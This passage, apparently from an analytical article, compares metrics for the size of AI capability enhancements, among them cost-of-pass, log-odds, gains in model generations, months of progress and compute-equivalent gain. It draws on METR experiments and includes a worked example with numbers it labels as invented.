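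The horizon also differs from the money that an agent saves. Suppose an agent achieves a 1 per cent speed-up for $500 and then needs another $2,500 for the next 0.2 per cent, which gives a horizon of $3,000. The sensible plan is to stop the agent after $500 and hire a person to continue. This saves $2,000, because a person would have cost $2,500 for the first 1 per cent. METR calls this $2,000 the cost saving and considers it closer to the agent's economic value than the horizon is, but harder to estimate.

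When agents beat people at every budget, with or without the enhancement, the curves never cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value. Time horizons fail similarly when a model completes most of even the longest tasks, as in the UK institute's tests without a token cap. METR notes that one human-based measure still works, the ratio of human cost to agent cost at a fixed score. If a job costs $1,000 by hand, $10 with the plain agent and $4 with the enhanced one, the ratio rises from 100 to 250. But the enhancement's gain is 10/4, or 2.5, whatever the human cost.

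People still do better than models at tasks where success depends on judgement, and human-based measures remain useful for those tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

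### Measures based on the pace of progress

A gain can also be compared with the difference between two generations of models:

gain in generations = (p* − p) / (next generation's score − p)

This comparison requires scores for both generations on the same tasks, but no compute figures. METR (2024) used one to estimate how much more capable a model might become after a safety test. It gave agents 195 tasks from 12 groups, including programming puzzles, server repairs and science questions, with a limit of 500,000 tokens per task. It started with the pretrained version of GPT-4 in a simple scaffold, then substituted the versions that OpenAI had trained further. Finally, it added its own better prompts and tools, and a reward model that chose among eight actions at each step.

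| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4, simple scaffold | 5% (± 2) |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, simple scaffold | 30% (± 6) |
| The same model with METR's tools and reward model | 38% (± 6) |

METR gives OpenAI's contribution as 26 points, presumably from unrounded scores, and calls it comparable to the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both had the full set of tools. That makes OpenAI's post-training worth about one generation. METR's own gain of 8 points would be about 0.3 of a generation, but it was not statistically significant. OpenAI's gain was about three times METR's in points and about six times METR's in log-odds.

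METR probably overstated OpenAI's contribution by spending only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. It also chose tasks of suitable difficulty for GPT-4 agents, which may have widened the differences between agents. However, the measured gains may be too small because METR couldn't fine-tune the model as freely as OpenAI or someone who stole the weights could. METR had also developed its tools mainly for GPT-4, so the measured gap between generations may be too wide, which would make gains expressed in generations too small.

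If GPT-4 took ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, the one-generation step between them corresponds to a CEG of about 10, and 0.3 of a generation to a CEG of about 2. Reporting the gain in generations avoids guessing the compute ratio, but generations vary in size, so the figure is hard to interpret without the names of the two models.

On a broad index, points can be converted into time:

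months = 12 × points gained / points per year at the frontier

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared two years earlier. At that rate, an enhancement that adds 3.5 points equals three months of progress. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 on the index, and DeepSeek-R1, which adds reasoning training to V3, scores 139.7. The 6.6-point difference equals nearly six months of progress.

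The result depends on the rate. Epoch AI's figure for models without reasoning training is 6 points a year, at which the same 6.6 points would be worth 13 months. The pace may also have changed since. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding that progress at the company had roughly doubled from its earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3. Outsiders can't check this fully, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the whole frontier were moving at 28 points a year, 3.5 points would be worth six weeks. A gain stated in months should therefore come with the rate used and the period that rate covers.

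Individual models also scatter around the trend. For mid-August 2026, Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for a new record-setting model ran from 161 to 170 points, equal to more than seven months of progress. An enhancement that helps greatly with one kind of task may also barely change an index that combines dozens of benchmarks.

### One enhancement, six results

Suppose a developer adds a checking step that raises the cost of an attempt from $0.10 to $0.20, and tests it on four benchmarks. All the numbers are invented. The CEGs come from straight-line fits, and the cost-of-pass is calculated as if every problem in a benchmark were equally hard.

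| | Science quiz | Mathematics | Programming | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 90% | 40% | 5% | 50% |
| Enhanced score | 95% | 60% | 15% | 65% |
| Next generation's plain score | 94% | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Points per tenfold increase in compute | 4 | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| **Percentage points** | 5 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| **Change in log-odds** | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 0.62 |
| **Share of errors removed** | 50% | 33% | 11% | 30% |
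| **Change in cost-of-pass** | +89% | +33% | −33% | +54% |
| **Gain in generations** | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| **CEG** | 18 | 6.3 | 3.2 | undefined |

Each benchmark ranks first on at least one measure. Mathematics has the largest gain in points. The quiz has the largest CEG, because more pretraining improves its score so little, and also the largest share of errors removed. Programming has the smallest CEG, but it is the only benchmark where the cost per correct answer fell, because the success rate tripled while the cost per attempt doubled.

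The CEG is undefined for instruction following because plain scores don't rise with compute. The other five measures still work. The next generation still scores 10 points more, perhaps because its developer trained it better rather than on more compute. The checking step raises scores by one and a half times as much.

The pattern would be different for a task that the plain model never completes. If the checking step raised the success rate from 0 to 10 per cent, the change in log-odds would be infinite, but the cost-of-pass would fall from infinity to $2, which would help anyone deciding whether to use the system.

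### Which measure to use

A buyer should usually start with the cost-of-pass on their own tasks, including the cost of checking the answers. This measure can mislead when mistakes are expensive. On the science quiz, the checking step raises the cost of a correct answer by 89 per cent. But if each wrong answer does $10 of damage, the step saves $0.50 per question by halving the errors, for an extra $0.10. METR's review covers such cases with a utility function, which sets how much money a given score is worth to the user, and rates each agent at its best level of spending.

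Generations or months on a broad index are better measures for forecasting general progress. They show how large an enhancement is relative to the usual pace of 14 points a year. However, adding them to a projection of that pace would count some progress twice, because the pace already includes the effects of reasoning training, better tools and longer answers.

For a safety evaluator, the main figure is the success rate on dangerous tasks at a generous fixed budget, with the best enhancements available. If success is rare, the change in log-odds is more informative than the change in percentage points. A rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent is less than one percentage point, but it cuts the average number of attempts an attacker needs from 1,000 to 100. The evaluator also has to allow for later enhancements, and measuring gains in model generations helps with this. METR's experiment suggests allowing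 a much larger margin for a raw pretrained model than for one that has already had competent post-training, though METR recommends using the results only for very approximate estimates. Where people still outperform agents, a time or expenditure horizon can give a sense of scale that a success rate doesn't.

None of these measures estimates how much training an enhancement replaces. Training compute still has advantages as the common unit that Davidson and colleagues wanted. A CEG doesn't depend on token prices, as dollar costs do, or on the pace of the field, as gains measured in months do. It needs no human baseline, so it still works on tasks where agents outperform everyone. It also relates directly to rules based on training compute. If an enhancement has a CEG of 10 on a biology benchmark, an enhanced model trained just below a legal compute threshold can match, on that benchmark, an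 unenhanced model trained with nearly ten times that much compute.
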